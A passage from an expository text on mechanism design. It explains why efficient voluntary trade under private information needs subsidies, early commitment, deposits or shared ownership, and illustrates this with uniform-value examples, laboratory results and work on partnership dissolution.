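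No other fixed transfer solves the problem. Without a fixed transfer, a buyer who values the good at 0 expects to lose 1/3, and a seller who values it at 1 expects to gain 1/6. The buyer will join only if paid at least 1/3, but the seller will pay at most 1/6. An outsider would have to supply the missing 1/6, which equals the deficit under Groves payments.

The two numbers agree because the two mechanisms make the same trades, so a party's expected payoffs under them can differ only by a constant that is the same for all its types. That constant is the 1/12 that each side gives up to cover the deficit. The operator cannot tell the types apart, so compensating the worst-off types means returning the 1/12 to everyone on each side. This restores the Groves payoffs and the deficit. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already proved a version of Williams's equivalence result in 1979, for decisions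 that vary smoothly with independent types.

One side can also bear the entire shortfall. When Richard Zeckhauser presented the idea at Stanford University, he offered to sell Arrow a necktie. The audience helped estimate how much Arrow might be willing to pay, and this estimate determined an incentive payment from Arrow to Zeckhauser for each price Zeckhauser might ask. The payment was the average amount by which Arrow's valuation would exceed the price, counting zero whenever it fell short. As Pratt and Zeckhauser explain, the seller then does best to ask what the tie is worth to him, and the tie sells whenever the buyer values it more.

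With uniform types, a seller with cost *c* asks *c* and receives an incentive payment of (1 − *c*)²/2 from the buyer, whether or not they trade. The seller never expects to lose by joining. A buyer with value *v* expects a net gain of *v*²/2 − 1/6, so buyers with values below about 0.58 would refuse to join. A buyer with value 0 expects to lose 1/6, which is the whole shortfall.

### What Bayesian truthfulness gives up

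Unlike Groves payments, the expected-externality mechanism makes honesty the best choice only on average, and only if the other party is honest too.

Suppose a buyer who values the good at 0.6 learns that the seller has reported 0.7. If the buyer reports honestly, there is no sale. By reporting slightly more than 0.7, the buyer raises the payment by only about 0.065 and gets a good worth 0.6. The buyer gains, but the good moves from someone who values it at 0.7 to someone who values it at 0.6. Reports therefore have to stay secret until both are in. Under Groves payments, the same buyer would have to pay 0.7 and would gain nothing by lying.

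Misreporting by one side also gives the other side a reason to misreport. If sellers exaggerated as they do with sealed offers, reporting 2*c*/3 + 1/4 instead of *c*, a buyer with value 0.5 would do best to report 0.75. The buyer gains by overstating because a higher report now raises the chance of trade by more than the operator assumed when it set the payments. The operator also has to know the distribution of types, because every payment depends on it.

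Balancing the budget generally requires settling for this weaker form of truthfulness, though d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that Groves payments can balance for certain quadratic valuations.

### Public goods

The mechanism also applies to decisions about shared projects. Suppose three people are considering a project, and each person's valuation, net of their share of the cost, is −3, −1, 1 or 7 euros with equal probability. Under the mechanism, the project goes ahead if the reported valuations add up to more than zero.

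| Valuation (€) | Expected externality (€) | Expected payoff (€) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.13 | −1.09 |
| −1 | 3.25 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 3.25 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 6.09 |

A person who reports 7 has the lowest expected externality because the project then always goes ahead, even when it makes the other two worse off. If one person values the project at 7 and the others each value it at −3, the total is 1 and the project goes ahead. The person at 7 pays about 1.13 and the others receive about 0.56 each, which reduces their losses from 3 to about 2.44. A majority vote would have blocked the project because votes don't measure how strongly people feel.

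People with negative valuations expect to lose, so they would veto the mechanism if they could. In *On the Legitimacy of Coercion for the Financing of Public Goods*, Bierbrauer (2009) asks when forcing them to take part is justified. He gives the example of a bridge that some people cross often and others rarely. If the rare users can refuse to pay more than the bridge is worth to them, the group builds too little. Removing that right lets the group build efficiently, and people who do not yet know how often they will cross expect to benefit.

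Whether people should be compelled to take part depends on who runs the project. If they could compel payment, a benevolent provider and a self-interested one would both choose the efficient amount, because it maximises the total surplus, but the self-interested provider would keep all of that surplus. A right to refuse protects users from this, because the provider then has to leave them their information rents. Bierbrauer concludes that people should accept compulsion from a benevolent provider and insist on voluntary participation when the provider's interests conflict strongly with theirs. A profit-maximising firm that collects the payments itself has such a conflict.

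The mechanism is also less useful in large groups whose members' valuations are independent. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, points out that when many people have independent valuations drawn from the same distribution, their average valuation is almost certain to be close to its expected value. If the cost per person is clearly above or below that value, a large group can decide without asking anyone and lose very little. Asking people matters much more when a common shock moves everyone's valuation up or down together, but such a shock makes the valuations correlated, and the simple formula for expected externalities relies on independence.

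### Laboratory tests

In an experiment at the University of Mannheim, 150 participants, mostly undergraduates, made decisions about a shared project in groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, they chose between two of four procedures: the expected-externality mechanism, a majority vote, a coin flip, and no project. A computer then picked one member of each group at random and applied that member's choice. In the first 12 rounds the participants chose a procedure before learning their own valuations, and in the last six they chose afterwards.

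The experiment used four sets of equally likely valuations. The table compares, in euros, the average group surplus that theory predicts with the surplus that participants' actual reports and votes would produce over all combinations of valuations.

| Possible valuations (€) | Expected externality, theory | Expected externality, actual | Majority vote, theory | Majority vote, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
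| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 1.59 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.34 |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 4.36 | 3.84 | 3.75 | 3.68 |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 1.36 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 3.28 | 2.93 | 2.02 | 2.24 |

The expected-externality mechanism lost between 11% and 32% of its theoretical surplus. It still did better than voting in the three settings where one extreme valuation made it important to know how strongly people felt, but worse in the fourth, symmetric setting, where voting is already close to efficient. Over the first 12 rounds, groups made the efficient decision 85% of the time with the mechanism and 77% with a vote, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

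Most of the loss came from participants who reported a valuation with the wrong sign, usually by claiming to like a project they disliked. This was a mistake, because an honest report was a best response even to the way the other participants actually behaved. The researchers added the fourth set of valuations, in which no two have the same size, in case people were confusing 3 with −3, but the wrong signs persisted.

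The participation problem was clear. Before learning their valuations, participants overwhelmingly preferred the mechanism or a vote to having no project. Once they knew them, those with negative valuations almost always chose no project when it was available, and those with valuations of −7 or −2 always did. But when the alternative was a coin flip, which might impose the project on them, most participants preferred the mechanism or a vote, even if they disliked the project.

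Making honesty a dominant strategy does not guarantee it in the laboratory either. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tested a mechanism with VCG payments in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*. Participants in groups of five or ten could report any valuation to the cent. Only about 10% of the reports exactly matched the true valuation, and one participant accounted for most of those. Almost all the reports had the right sign, but the misreporting cost far more than the researchers expected.

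People may also depart from the predicted behaviour because they care about each other's payoffs. Bierbrauer, Ockenfels and colleagues, in *Robust Mechanism Design and Social Preferences*, tested a bilateral trading mechanism that is optimal for selfish traders. A non-negligible fraction of participants did not behave as predicted, and models of social preferences could explain why. With two parties, expected-externality payments remove one such motive for lying. In the uniform example, the buyer's report costs the seller *v*²/2 on average and the buyer pays the seller exactly that amount, so a buyer who wants to help or hurt the seller cannot change the seller's average payoff by lying.

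## Agreeing to a mechanism before private information arrives

Some traders refuse to join the expected-externality mechanism only because they already know their types when they decide. If both sides commit before learning their types, every worthwhile sale can go through without a subsidy.

The parties can agree to a mechanism *ex ante*, before either learns any type; *interim*, when each knows only its own type; or *ex post*, when both types are known to both parties.

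A trader's willingness to join can change from one stage to the next. In the uniform example, the symmetric version of the mechanism gives each side an average gain of 1/12, so both would join ex ante. A buyer who values the good at 0.6 would still join at the interim stage, but not after learning that the seller's cost is 0.7, because the buyer would then pay without getting the good.

### Why early consent removes the impossibility

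The budget test uses each party's minimum gain because every type must be willing to join. If the parties consent ex ante, only their average gains matter, and the test becomes

Σᵢ { E[*S*] − E[*o*ᵢ] } ≥ (*n* − 1) E[*S*].

The left side is *n*E[*S*] minus the sum of the parties' average status quo payoffs, so the condition reduces to E[*S*] ≥ Σᵢ E[*o*ᵢ]. This always holds, because *S* is the greatest total the parties can achieve and keeping the status quo is one of their options. In the uniform example, the buyer contributes 2/3 to the left side and the seller contributes 1/6, for a total of 5/6, while the condition requires only 2/3. The extra 1/6 is the average gain from trade, which the parties can divide as they like with a fixed transfer.

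In this example, only one side needs to agree early. The buyer's minimum of 1/2 and the seller's average of 1/6 add up to exactly 2/3. So a buyer who already knows *v* can trade efficiently with a seller who does not yet know *c*, although the seller then only breaks even on average. The necktie sale works the same way with the roles reversed.

Even rough early information can bring the impossibility back if both sides have it. Suppose that at signing each party knows only whether its type is above or below 0.5. A buyer in the lower half expects to gain 1/24 from Groves payments and will pay no more than that to join. The operator can charge a buyer in the upper half at most 1/12, because at any higher charge this buyer would sign up as a low-value one. The average charge is therefore at most 1/16 on each side, or 1/8 in total, which doesn't cover the deficit of 1/6. The parties must sign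 before they learn even this much, which is hard to arrange if the date when each learns its type is also private.

### Keeping the parties in

A party that receives bad news after signing wants to leave. One remedy is a deposit, which each party pays at signing and loses if it withdraws. In the uniform example, a deposit of 1/12 from each side is enough. A buyer who learns that *v* is 0 expects to lose 1/12 whether it stays or leaves, and every other buyer does better by staying. The seller's case is symmetric. The deposits lower what each party gets by withdrawing, which raises the two minima in the budget test from a total of 1/2 to the required 2/3.

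If the parties can still leave after seeing both reports, the deposits have to cover the largest possible loss instead of the largest expected one. A seller with a cost just below 1 who meets a buyer with a slightly higher value must sell for about 1/4, so the seller's deposit would have to be 3/4. The buyer can lose at most 1/4. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's alternative two-party rule, which begins by splitting the gains equally, reduces the seller's deposit to 1/4, which is still three times what each side expects to gain from the arrangement.

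A party without that much money cannot pay the deposit, and threatening to sue it for the same amount later achieves little. Risk aversion is a separate problem, because a cautious enough party would choose a fixed price of 0.5 over the efficient mechanism even before learning its type. The fixed price gives each side 1/16 on average and never a loss, while the efficient mechanism gives each side 1/12 on average but sometimes a substantial loss.

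The law also limits how firmly people can bind themselves. Common-law courts refuse to enforce sums they regard as penalties, and they sometimes release a party when events defeat the purpose of a contract. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), a man had rented rooms to watch a coronation procession that was then postponed. An English court excused him from paying the balance, though the owner kept the £25 already paid. Compte and Jehiel point out in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that most employment contracts let employees resign, while employers usually have less freedom to replace them. *Conflict with Quitting Rights* considers a dispute in which only one side has private information and the parties can either settle cheaply or go to court. If either party can abandon the talks at any stage, no settlement procedure with a balanced budget can guarantee each of them what they would expect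 from litigation.

Making exit expensive can keep parties in a deal they would be sensible to leave. In *Flexibility Versus Security in Agency Contracts with Moral Hazard*, Bozzoli and Pommey (2026) study a project owner who, after a contractor has put in the work, privately learns what it would cost to continue. Easy termination lets the owner drop a project that has become too costly, but it weakens the contractor's incentive to work hard.

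### Changing the agreement by mutual consent

A deposit deters one party from leaving alone, but it doesn't stop both from changing the deal, since they can agree to return the money. Holmstrom and Myerson call a decision rule *durable* if the parties, each knowing their own type, would never vote unanimously to replace it with an alternative a neutral outsider proposes.

An efficient, budget-balanced mechanism survives such a vote if the parties are risk neutral and share a common prior. A party's vote matters only if the other side votes for the change, so each should support the change only if it expects to gain given the other's support. But the efficient mechanism already produces the greatest possible total surplus for every pair of types, so whatever one side gains from a replacement, the other must lose at least as much. They therefore cannot both expect to gain.

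Mechanisms that fall short of full efficiency are more exposed to renegotiation. The best unsubsidised mechanism in the uniform example blocks a sale between a buyer who values the good at 0.6 and a seller who values it at 0.5, but once they know each other's values, they would like to trade anyway. Traders who expect a second chance have a reason to report differently the first time. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of a rule that the parties may unanimously reject even though no other truthful rule is better for everyone. They also prove that some efficient rules are durable.

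One of the parties, rather than an outsider, can start the renegotiation. *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation* (Evans and Reiche, 2013) gives the example of a firm whose headquarters sets a price schedule for all its shops. After a customer places an order, the salesperson may want to offer a larger quantity at a discount. If the order revealed exactly how much the customer valued the good, the salesperson could take all the remaining gains from trade, so customers would have a reason to understate their demand.

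Evans and Reiche show that many schedules nevertheless survive renegotiation. Customers randomise among the orders meant for types below their own, which leaves the salesperson so uncertain about their types that the best response is to offer the original schedule again. Customers then choose what they would have chosen if nobody could renegotiate. For a schedule to survive, no customer may buy more than the efficient quantity or less than the salesperson would have sold them without the schedule, and quantities must not rise too steeply from one type to the next. The result applies only when just one side has private information.

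### Royalty contracts

A seller can also commit through an outsider. Basford, Condorelli and Kasyap (2026), in *Commitment via Third-Party Contracts in Bilateral Trade*, analyse trade in which a buyer who knows *v* makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Before learning *c*, the seller signs a public contract with a third party, such as the licensor of a technology. The contract sets a fixed fee and a royalty that depends on the buyer's price and is due only if there is a sale. The royalty can be negative, in which case the third party pays the seller.

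With uniform types and no contract, the buyer offers *v*/2 and the seller accepts if *c* is lower. The average gain from trade is 1/8. Under the efficient contract, the third party matches whatever price the buyer pays. The buyer still offers *v*/2, but the seller now receives *v* in total, so she accepts exactly when *v* exceeds *c*. For example, a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.3, the third party adds 0.3, and a seller with a cost of 0.5 accepts. The subsidy costs the third party 1/6 on average, which the seller's fixed fee covers.

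If the seller pays this fee at signing, it acts as a deposit. A seller who later learns that *c* is high cannot get the fee back, and so gains nothing by withdrawing. The buyer pays only when a sale takes place, and never more than *v*.

But the seller has little reason to sign, because the buyer receives the entire gain from trade. The contract that is best for the seller sets a royalty of 2 − 3*p* at price *p*, so the third party collects on low prices and pays out on high ones. Trade then happens only when *c* is at most 2*v* − 1. The seller's average gain doubles from 1/24 to 1/12, the buyer's falls from 1/12 to 1/24, and the total stays at 1/8. Basford and colleagues therefore expect the efficient version to appeal mainly to a public agency that licenses sellers. They compare it to US offshore oil leasing, where companies bid a large sum up front and the government can later reduce their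 royalties.

Either contract works only if the buyer can see it and the third party cannot get out of it. Suppose a profit-seeking third party has promised to add 0.3 to the buyer's offer of 0.3. A seller with a cost of 0.5 would gain 0.1 from the sale, so the third party could pay that seller 0.2 to refuse, and both would be better off. A buyer who expects this treats the contract as worthless. A third party that wants to maximise total welfare has no reason to make such a payment. The royalty must also depend on the price, not only on whether a sale occurs, because a flat payment per sale cannot make trade efficient in the uniform example.

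### Hold-up

Early agreement matters most when someone has to invest before trading. Suppose a seller must spend 60 on a custom part before the buyer learns whether it is worth 50 or 100, with equal probability. The part is worth 75 on average, so making it is efficient. But once the seller has spent the money, it can expect at most 50 from an informed buyer, whether it charges 50 and always sells or charges 100 and sells half the time. A seller who foresees this does not make the part. Economists call this problem *hold-up*.

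The buyer and seller can solve this problem by signing a contract in advance at a price of 65. The seller expects to gain 5 and the buyer 10. A buyer who later learns that the part is worth only 50 would lose 15 by paying, so the contract needs a deposit of at least 15 to keep that buyer from backing out.

Committing early also gives each party a better incentive to invest in raising its own valuation. In the uniform example, a buyer at 0.8 trades with probability 0.8 under an efficient mechanism, so raising *v* by 0.01 is worth about 0.008 to the pair. Under the expected-externality mechanism, the buyer receives the whole gain. If the seller chooses the most profitable price after the investment, the buyer trades with probability 0.6 and gains only 0.006, so some investments that would benefit the pair are unprofitable for the buyer.

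Sometimes nobody can fix the trading mechanism in advance. In *A mechanism-design approach to property rights* (Dworczak and Muir, 2023), a designer instead protects the investor by granting a menu of rights beforehand. These rights determine what the investor can fall back on when the other party later proposes terms. Basford and colleagues find that, in their setting, a suitable royalty contract can achieve any outcome that giving the seller such rights would achieve.

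### Proposals from a party that already knows its type

Parties often start negotiating after they have learned private information, and a proposal can then reveal some of it. This is the *informed-principal problem*, where the principal is whoever proposes the mechanism. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, give the example of a seller who offers a warranty. The buyer may pay more both because the warranty is valuable and because the offer suggests that the good is reliable.

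Myerson (1983), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, describes a dilemma for a proposer with private information. To conceal that information, the proposer must choose the same mechanism whatever it knows, but what it knows affects which mechanism it prefers. It can resolve this by proposing, whatever it knows, one broad mechanism that lets it choose among several options later. The other party then learns nothing from the proposal itself.

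When types are independent and each party cares only about its own valuation, a proposer who already knows its type can do as well on average as one who chose the mechanism before learning it. Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, prove that an equilibrium with this outcome exists when utility is quasilinear. Other equilibria may exist, because the other party might draw almost any conclusion from an unexpected offer, so the prediction depends on which equilibrium one selects. Their 2025 paper proposes a selection rule and shows that this rule and the one Myerson proposed in 1983 lead to the same average payoff. Mylovanov and Tröger (2026), in *Neutral optimum in private-values settings*, connect Myerson's rule to the others economists had proposed for such cases.

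However, the best mechanism for the proposer is usually not efficient. In the uniform example, a seller who faces an informed buyer does best by asking (1 + *c*)/2. The price reveals the seller's cost, but this doesn't hurt the seller because the buyer cares only about the price. With a cost of 0.5, the seller asks 0.75, and the buyer who values the good at 0.6 refuses. Average gains from trade are 1/8, the same as when the buyer makes the offer.

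The outcome changes if the buyer commits before learning *v*. A seller who already knows *c* can then charge an advance fee of (1 − *c*)²/2 for an option to buy the good at price *c*. The buyer breaks even on average and later uses the option exactly when *v* exceeds *c*. Because the seller collects all the gains from trade, the seller wants them to be as large as possible and so chooses efficient trade without outside pressure.

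When both sides already know their types, bargaining over mechanisms can itself reveal information and restrict what they can agree on. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, characterises these restrictions and finds at least one set of bargaining rules that avoids them, so informed parties can reach the same incentive-efficient outcomes as parties who commit early. Such rules cannot make bilateral trade efficient if either side can refuse and keep the status quo, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

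*Bargaining with Mechanisms* (Pęski, 2024) models two privately informed parties who make repeated offers, each of which can be an entire mechanism. The proposer in each round is chosen at random, and each party has two possible types. Each party can secure at least its probability of being the proposer times the profit it would make if it owned the good and made a single price offer. When the parties are patient, the outcome is interim efficient, meaning that no other truthful mechanism would be better for every type. The good still sometimes goes to the party that values it less.

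## Shared ownership and the dissolution of partnerships

Early commitment makes trade efficient only if something, such as a deposit, holds the parties to the agreement once they know their types. Dividing ownership of the good can remove the need for early commitment. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) studies partners who jointly own something only one of them can keep, such as a family house or a small firm. It proves that the partners can often transfer it to whoever values it most, without a subsidy or forcing anyone to take part, as long as no single share is too large. This holds even if the partners already know their own valuations when they decide whether to join.

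A partner with share *r* who values the whole good at *v* has a stake worth *rv* to them if no one trades. The share can be a fraction of a divisible asset, a right to use the good part of the time, or a chance of winning it in a lottery.

### Why part-owners exaggerate less

A buyer always gains from a lower price and a seller from a higher one. But a partner who owns half the good sells if the other partner values it more and buys if the other partner values it less. If valuations are uniform on [0,1], a partner who values the good at 0.5 is equally likely to buy or sell, so overstating their valuation would help them as a seller as much as it would hurt them as a buyer.

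Suppose two equal partners submit sealed bids for the whole good, and the higher bidder buys the other's half for half the average of the two bids. Loertscher and Marx (2024) explain in *Bargaining among partners* that a partner with value *v* then bids 2*v*/3 + 1/6. A partner with value 0.6 bids about 0.57, whereas a buyer with the same value bid only 0.48 in the sealed-offer game. Both partners use the same formula, so the one with the higher value always bids more and gets the good. If their values are 0.6 and 0.5, the winner pays about 0.27 for a half worth 0.3 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser.

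Sharing also changes which type gains least from joining. When a partner's valuation *v* rises slightly, their expected payoff inside an efficient mechanism rises in proportion to their chance of getting the good, while their payoff from staying out rises in proportion to their share. The gain from joining therefore falls with *v* while that chance is below the share, and rises once it is above. The worst-off type is the one that expects to end up with its initial share. A partner of this type is on average neither a buyer nor a seller, so they have no reason to overstate or understate their valuation, and the mechanism does not have to pay them to report it truthfully.

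For two equal partners, the worst-off type is 0.5, and a partner of that type still expects an efficient reallocation to produce a joint gain of 1/8. Adding this figure for both partners gives 1/4, which exceeds the average joint gain of 1/6 and leaves a surplus of 1/12. Ordinary bilateral trade leaves a deficit of 1/6.

### How large a share can be

Suppose that *n* partners draw their valuations independently from the same distribution. Let *F*(*u*) be the probability that one partner's valuation is below *u*, and let *G*(*u*) = *F*(*u*)ⁿ⁻¹ be the probability that all the others' valuations are. Partner *i*'s worst-off type, *w*ᵢ, is the one for which *G*(*w*ᵢ) = *r*ᵢ. Cramton and colleagues prove that efficient dissolution is possible if and only if

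Σᵢ (*A*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ) ≥ 0,

where *A*ᵢ is the integral of *u*[1 − *F*(*u*)] d*G*(*u*) over valuations above *w*ᵢ, and *B*ᵢ is the integral of *uF*(*u*) d*G*(*u*) over valuations below it. The sum is the money left for the worst-off types after the mechanism has given everyone a reason to be honest. For two equal partners with uniform valuations, each contributes 1/24, which again gives the surplus of 1/12.

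The budget test gives a simpler condition when valuations are uniform. A partner with value *v* expects the highest valuation in the group to be (*n* − 1)/*n* + *v*ⁿ/*n*, and gives up *r*ᵢ*v* by joining. The difference is smallest when *v*ⁿ⁻¹ = *r*ᵢ, where it equals (*n* − 1)/*n* times 1 − *r*ᵢ^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). The test requires these minima to add up to at least *n* − 1 times the average highest valuation, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). This simplifies to

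Σᵢ *r*ᵢ^(*n*/(*n* − 1)) ≤ *n*/(*n* + 1).

For two partners, the squares of the shares must add up to at most 2/3. Equal shares give 1/2, which passes, but sole ownership gives 1. The larger share can be at most about 79%. If every division of the good is equally likely, 58% of two-person partnerships pass, as do 93% of those with four partners and 99% of those with six.

Outsiders can take part as well. If two people each own half the good and two others own nothing, the left side is 0.794, below the limit of 0.8, so the four can still allocate the good efficiently.

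If the partners' valuations are all drawn from the same distribution, a partnership with equal shares can be dissolved efficiently, whatever that distribution is. Efficient trade is never possible when one person owns the whole asset, however many potential buyers there are. Any other division of shares can be dissolved efficiently for at least some distributions.

### A bidding game for unequal partners

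The simple auction pays every loser the same amount, whatever share they gave up, so a large shareholder may refuse to join. Cramton and colleagues therefore propose a game in which the highest bidder gets the good and every partner pays their own bid minus the average of the other partners' bids. These payments sum to zero. Because the formula applies to losers too, the second-highest bidder may also have to pay when there are three or more partners.

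With two partners and uniform valuations, the equilibrium bid is *v*²/2, so the game is the expected-externality mechanism in the form of an auction.

Before the bidding, the smaller owner compensates the larger owner with a fixed side-payment, which in this case is (*r*₁² − *r*₂²)/4, where *r*₁ is the larger share. Suppose the shares are 70% and 30%, so the side-payment is 0.1. If the larger owner values the good at 0.5 and the smaller owner at 0.6, they bid 0.125 and 0.18, and the smaller owner gets the good and pays the larger owner the 0.055 difference. The larger owner gives up a share they value at 0.35 and receives only 0.155 in total. They still had a reason to join, because with a valuation of 0.5 their expected gain was about 0.04.

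The game can efficiently dissolve every partnership that any other mechanism can, but whoever sets the side-payments has to know the distribution of valuations. The simple auction does not require that knowledge, and only the winner pays. It works for any distribution when the partners have equal shares, but in a large group it fails unless the shares are nearly equal. The table gives the limits for uniform valuations.

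| Number of partners | Equal share | Largest share, bidding game | Largest share, simple auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 79% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 5% | 82% | 5.54% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 88% | 0.511% |

### Buy-or-sell clauses

Many two-person partnerships use a simpler rule, often called a shotgun clause or Texas shootout. One partner names a price, and the other must either buy the first partner's share or sell their own at that price.

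The clause would be efficient if the proposer named their true valuation as the price, because the other partner would then buy exactly when they valued the good more. But an honest proposer gains nothing, since they buy or sell at a price equal to their own valuation. With uniform valuations, the formula in Loertscher and Marx gives the proposer's best price for the whole good as (*v* + *r*)/2, where *v* is the proposer's valuation and *r* is their share. A half-owner who values the good at 0.6 will probably be the buyer, and so names 0.55. If the other partner values it at 0.58, they buy it even though the proposer values it more.

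With equal shares, this kind of mistake happens one time in eight and loses 1/16 of the possible gains. The clause also gives the proposer an average gain of about 0.02, compared with about 0.14 for the other partner, so each would rather wait for the other to name a price.

Laboratory evidence is more favorable to the clause. *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory* (Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal, 2012) compared it with an auction in which the winner's bid sets the price. Theory explained many of the patterns, but it did not easily explain why many participants bid their true valuations, especially under the clause. As a result, the clause was at least as efficient as the auction. In the uniform example, an honest proposer gives up an average gain of only 0.02, and honesty removes the inefficiency. Business partners with more money at stake and lawyers to advise them might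 be less willing to give up that gain.

### Which rights allow efficient bargaining

Equal shares suit identical partners because each is equally likely to end up with the good. *A simple status quo that ensures participation (with application to efficient bargaining)* (Segal and Whinston, 2011) generalises this idea to parties who differ. It shows that everyone is willing to take part if the status quo is a lottery that gives each outcome the same probability as the efficient mechanism does.

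To see why, suppose that a party joins and reports a type drawn at random from its own distribution. If types are independent and the others are truthful, the party faces the same lottery over outcomes as it would by staying out. Fixed transfers can make its average payment zero, so joining and reporting at random is as good as staying out. Telling the truth is at least as good as reporting at random, so joining and telling the truth is at least as good as staying out. A fixed division equal to the average efficient outcome also works when the total surplus is convex in the decision, as it is when each partner's payoff is proportional to their share.

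Suppose one partner's valuation is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is uniform on [0.4,1.4]. The second partner has the higher valuation 82% of the time, so shares of 18% and 82% allow efficient dissolution. The budget test is also met by any other division that gives the first partner between about 7% and 53%, so equal shares only just qualify.

Segal and Whinston later identified a wide class of rights for which efficient bargaining is impossible. The main condition is that each party has a type that could stay out without ever changing the efficient outcome, such as a buyer who values the good at 0 or a seller who values it at 1. Half-owners with the same range of valuations have no such type, since a partner at 0 should sell and a partner at 1 should buy. If a party can harm others while staying out, this type must also be the worst one for the others to face. The proof also requires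 that the parties can sometimes divide the gains in more than one way without any group being able to do better by itself.

This class includes some rights that look like compromises, such as what lawyers call a liability rule, where the seller owns the good but the buyer may take it for a fixed price without the seller's consent. In the uniform example, the best price is 0.5, the seller's average valuation, and it reduces the subsidy needed for efficient trade from 1/6 to 1/24. Without a subsidy, an option price close to 0 or 1, which weakens ownership only slightly, leads to smaller total gains than giving one party outright ownership.

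*Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* (Neeman 1999) applies the idea of shared rights to a firm whose factory pollutes a town. If the firm may produce as much as it likes, the residents have to pay it to cut back, and each has a reason to understate the harm and let the others pay. If every resident can veto production, the firm has to pay them all, and each has a reason to exaggerate the harm. Giving the firm a right to produce up to some intermediate level makes these motives counteract each other.

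In Neeman's example with fifteen residents, efficient voluntary bargaining is possible if the firm is allowed to produce at between 53.1% and 53.8% of capacity. If the gains in profit from extra production and in residents' welfare from cleaner air are slightly less steady, no permitted level works, and an arbitrator would have to compel someone to take part. When payoffs are proportional to output and everyone knows the firm's profitability, the compulsion needed shrinks exponentially as the number of residents grows.

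Efficiency can depend on bargaining power as well as ownership. Loertscher and Marx represent bargaining power by the weight the mechanism gives to each party's payoff. When the parties' ranges of valuations overlap, efficiency requires equal weights, though it usually allows many divisions of ownership. A party with more power accepts smaller total gains to get a larger payoff for itself. With equal shares and uniform valuations, the best mechanism for a partner who controls the terms gives the good to the wrong person one time in eight, as often as the buy-or-sell clause does. Neither power nor ownership affects efficiency if the ranges are far enough apart, for example when one partner's valuation is uniform on [0,1] and the other's on [2,3].

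### Trading two goods

Spreading ownership more evenly does not always help when there is more than one good. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) consider two parties and two different goods. Each party has a private valuation for each good alone and for the pair. The goods are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts, and substitutes if it is worth less.

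| | One party owns both goods | Each party owns one good |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | Impossible | Possible for some distributions |
| Substitutes | Possible for some distributions | Impossible |

Suppose two firms each own one of two patents. A single patent is worth at most 1 to either firm, and each firm's value for the pair is drawn independently and uniformly from between 3 and 4. The firms can auction the pair, with the winner paying the loser half the average of the two bids. The bids are always above 3, so the loser receives more than 1.5, which is better than keeping one patent. The winner also gains. The firms are in effect equal partners in the pair, and neither knows in advance whether it will buy or sell.

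When the goods are substitutes and each party owns one, this uncertainty disappears, because each party is a seller of its own good and a buyer of the other's. The worst-off type values its own good as highly as possible and the other at nothing, so the gains from trade cannot cover the payments needed to get everyone to participate and report their values honestly.

The possibility result for substitutes with a single owner applies more narrowly. It depends on cases where owning both goods is worse than owning one, perhaps because each patent carries maintenance fees or each licence brings legal obligations. An owner who could discard the unwanted good at no cost would not need to trade to escape that burden, and the result would no longer hold.

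If the two goods are identical, a single number describes each party's private information. Efficient trade is then impossible whenever one party owns both units, but it can be possible when each party owns one, whether the units are complements or substitutes.

### Who assigns the shares

Shared ownership does not help if the seller owns the whole good and the seller and buyer each already know their own valuation. Selling the buyer a half-share would itself be a trade under private information. If they could always agree on that sale and then dissolve the partnership efficiently, the two steps together would be an efficient, voluntary and unsubsidised way to trade, which Myerson and Satterthwaite proved impossible.

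So someone has to assign the shares before the parties learn their types, and the parties can do this themselves. With uniform valuations, the buyer could pay 1/4 for half the good, which is what that half is worth to the seller on average, and they could agree to hold the simple auction later. Each would expect to gain 1/12, as much as from the symmetric expected-externality mechanism. They would not need a deposit to stop either of them from withdrawing, because every type expects to gain from the auction.

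However, moving the good again later may be expensive. *Reallocation Costs and Efficiency* (Salant and Siegel, 2012) studies two parties who divide an asset before they know its value to them and can reallocate it afterwards at a cost. A contract covering both steps gives them the highest expected surplus that the initial division allows, but the best initial division then depends on those costs.

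A public body can choose the shares when it hands out a new right. The work of Cramton and colleagues began with a plan by the US Federal Communications Commission to allocate mobile-telephone licences by lottery. Before the draw, each of *n* applicants in effect owned a 1/*n* share, so they could have formed a group and allocated the licence efficiently through the bidding game. Holding the lottery first creates a sole owner, and the licence may then not reach the applicant who values it most, even if the winner can resell it. With two applicants and uniform valuations, resale can achieve at most 84% of the gains.

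Legislators would find it harder to choose the right shares in advance for many different disputes, because those shares depend on the parties' preferences and beliefs. Neeman replies that efficient rights, where they exist, form a range, so laws could set them for broad classes of cases. But the range in the factory example is less than one percentage point wide, and a general rule could easily set shares outside it.

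Shares that make later trade easier can also discourage investment. Dworczak and Muir (2023) describe this as a trade-off in assigning property rights, since an unconditional right encourages its owner to invest but may keep the asset from someone who could use it better. Suppose one of two equal partners pays for a repair that both can see and that adds 0.1 to the good's value for each of them. In the simple auction, both bids rise by 0.1, so the winner pays the other partner an extra 0.05. The partner who paid for the repair therefore receives only half its benefit, and will not make the repair if it costs more than 0.05.

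## Repeated trade between the same parties

Early commitment and shared ownership both depend on an arrangement that the parties make before they learn their types. A buyer and seller who trade with each other regularly may not need such an arrangement. A party who refuses to take part today can lose all the later trades too, so even a party with nothing to gain today may have a reason to join.

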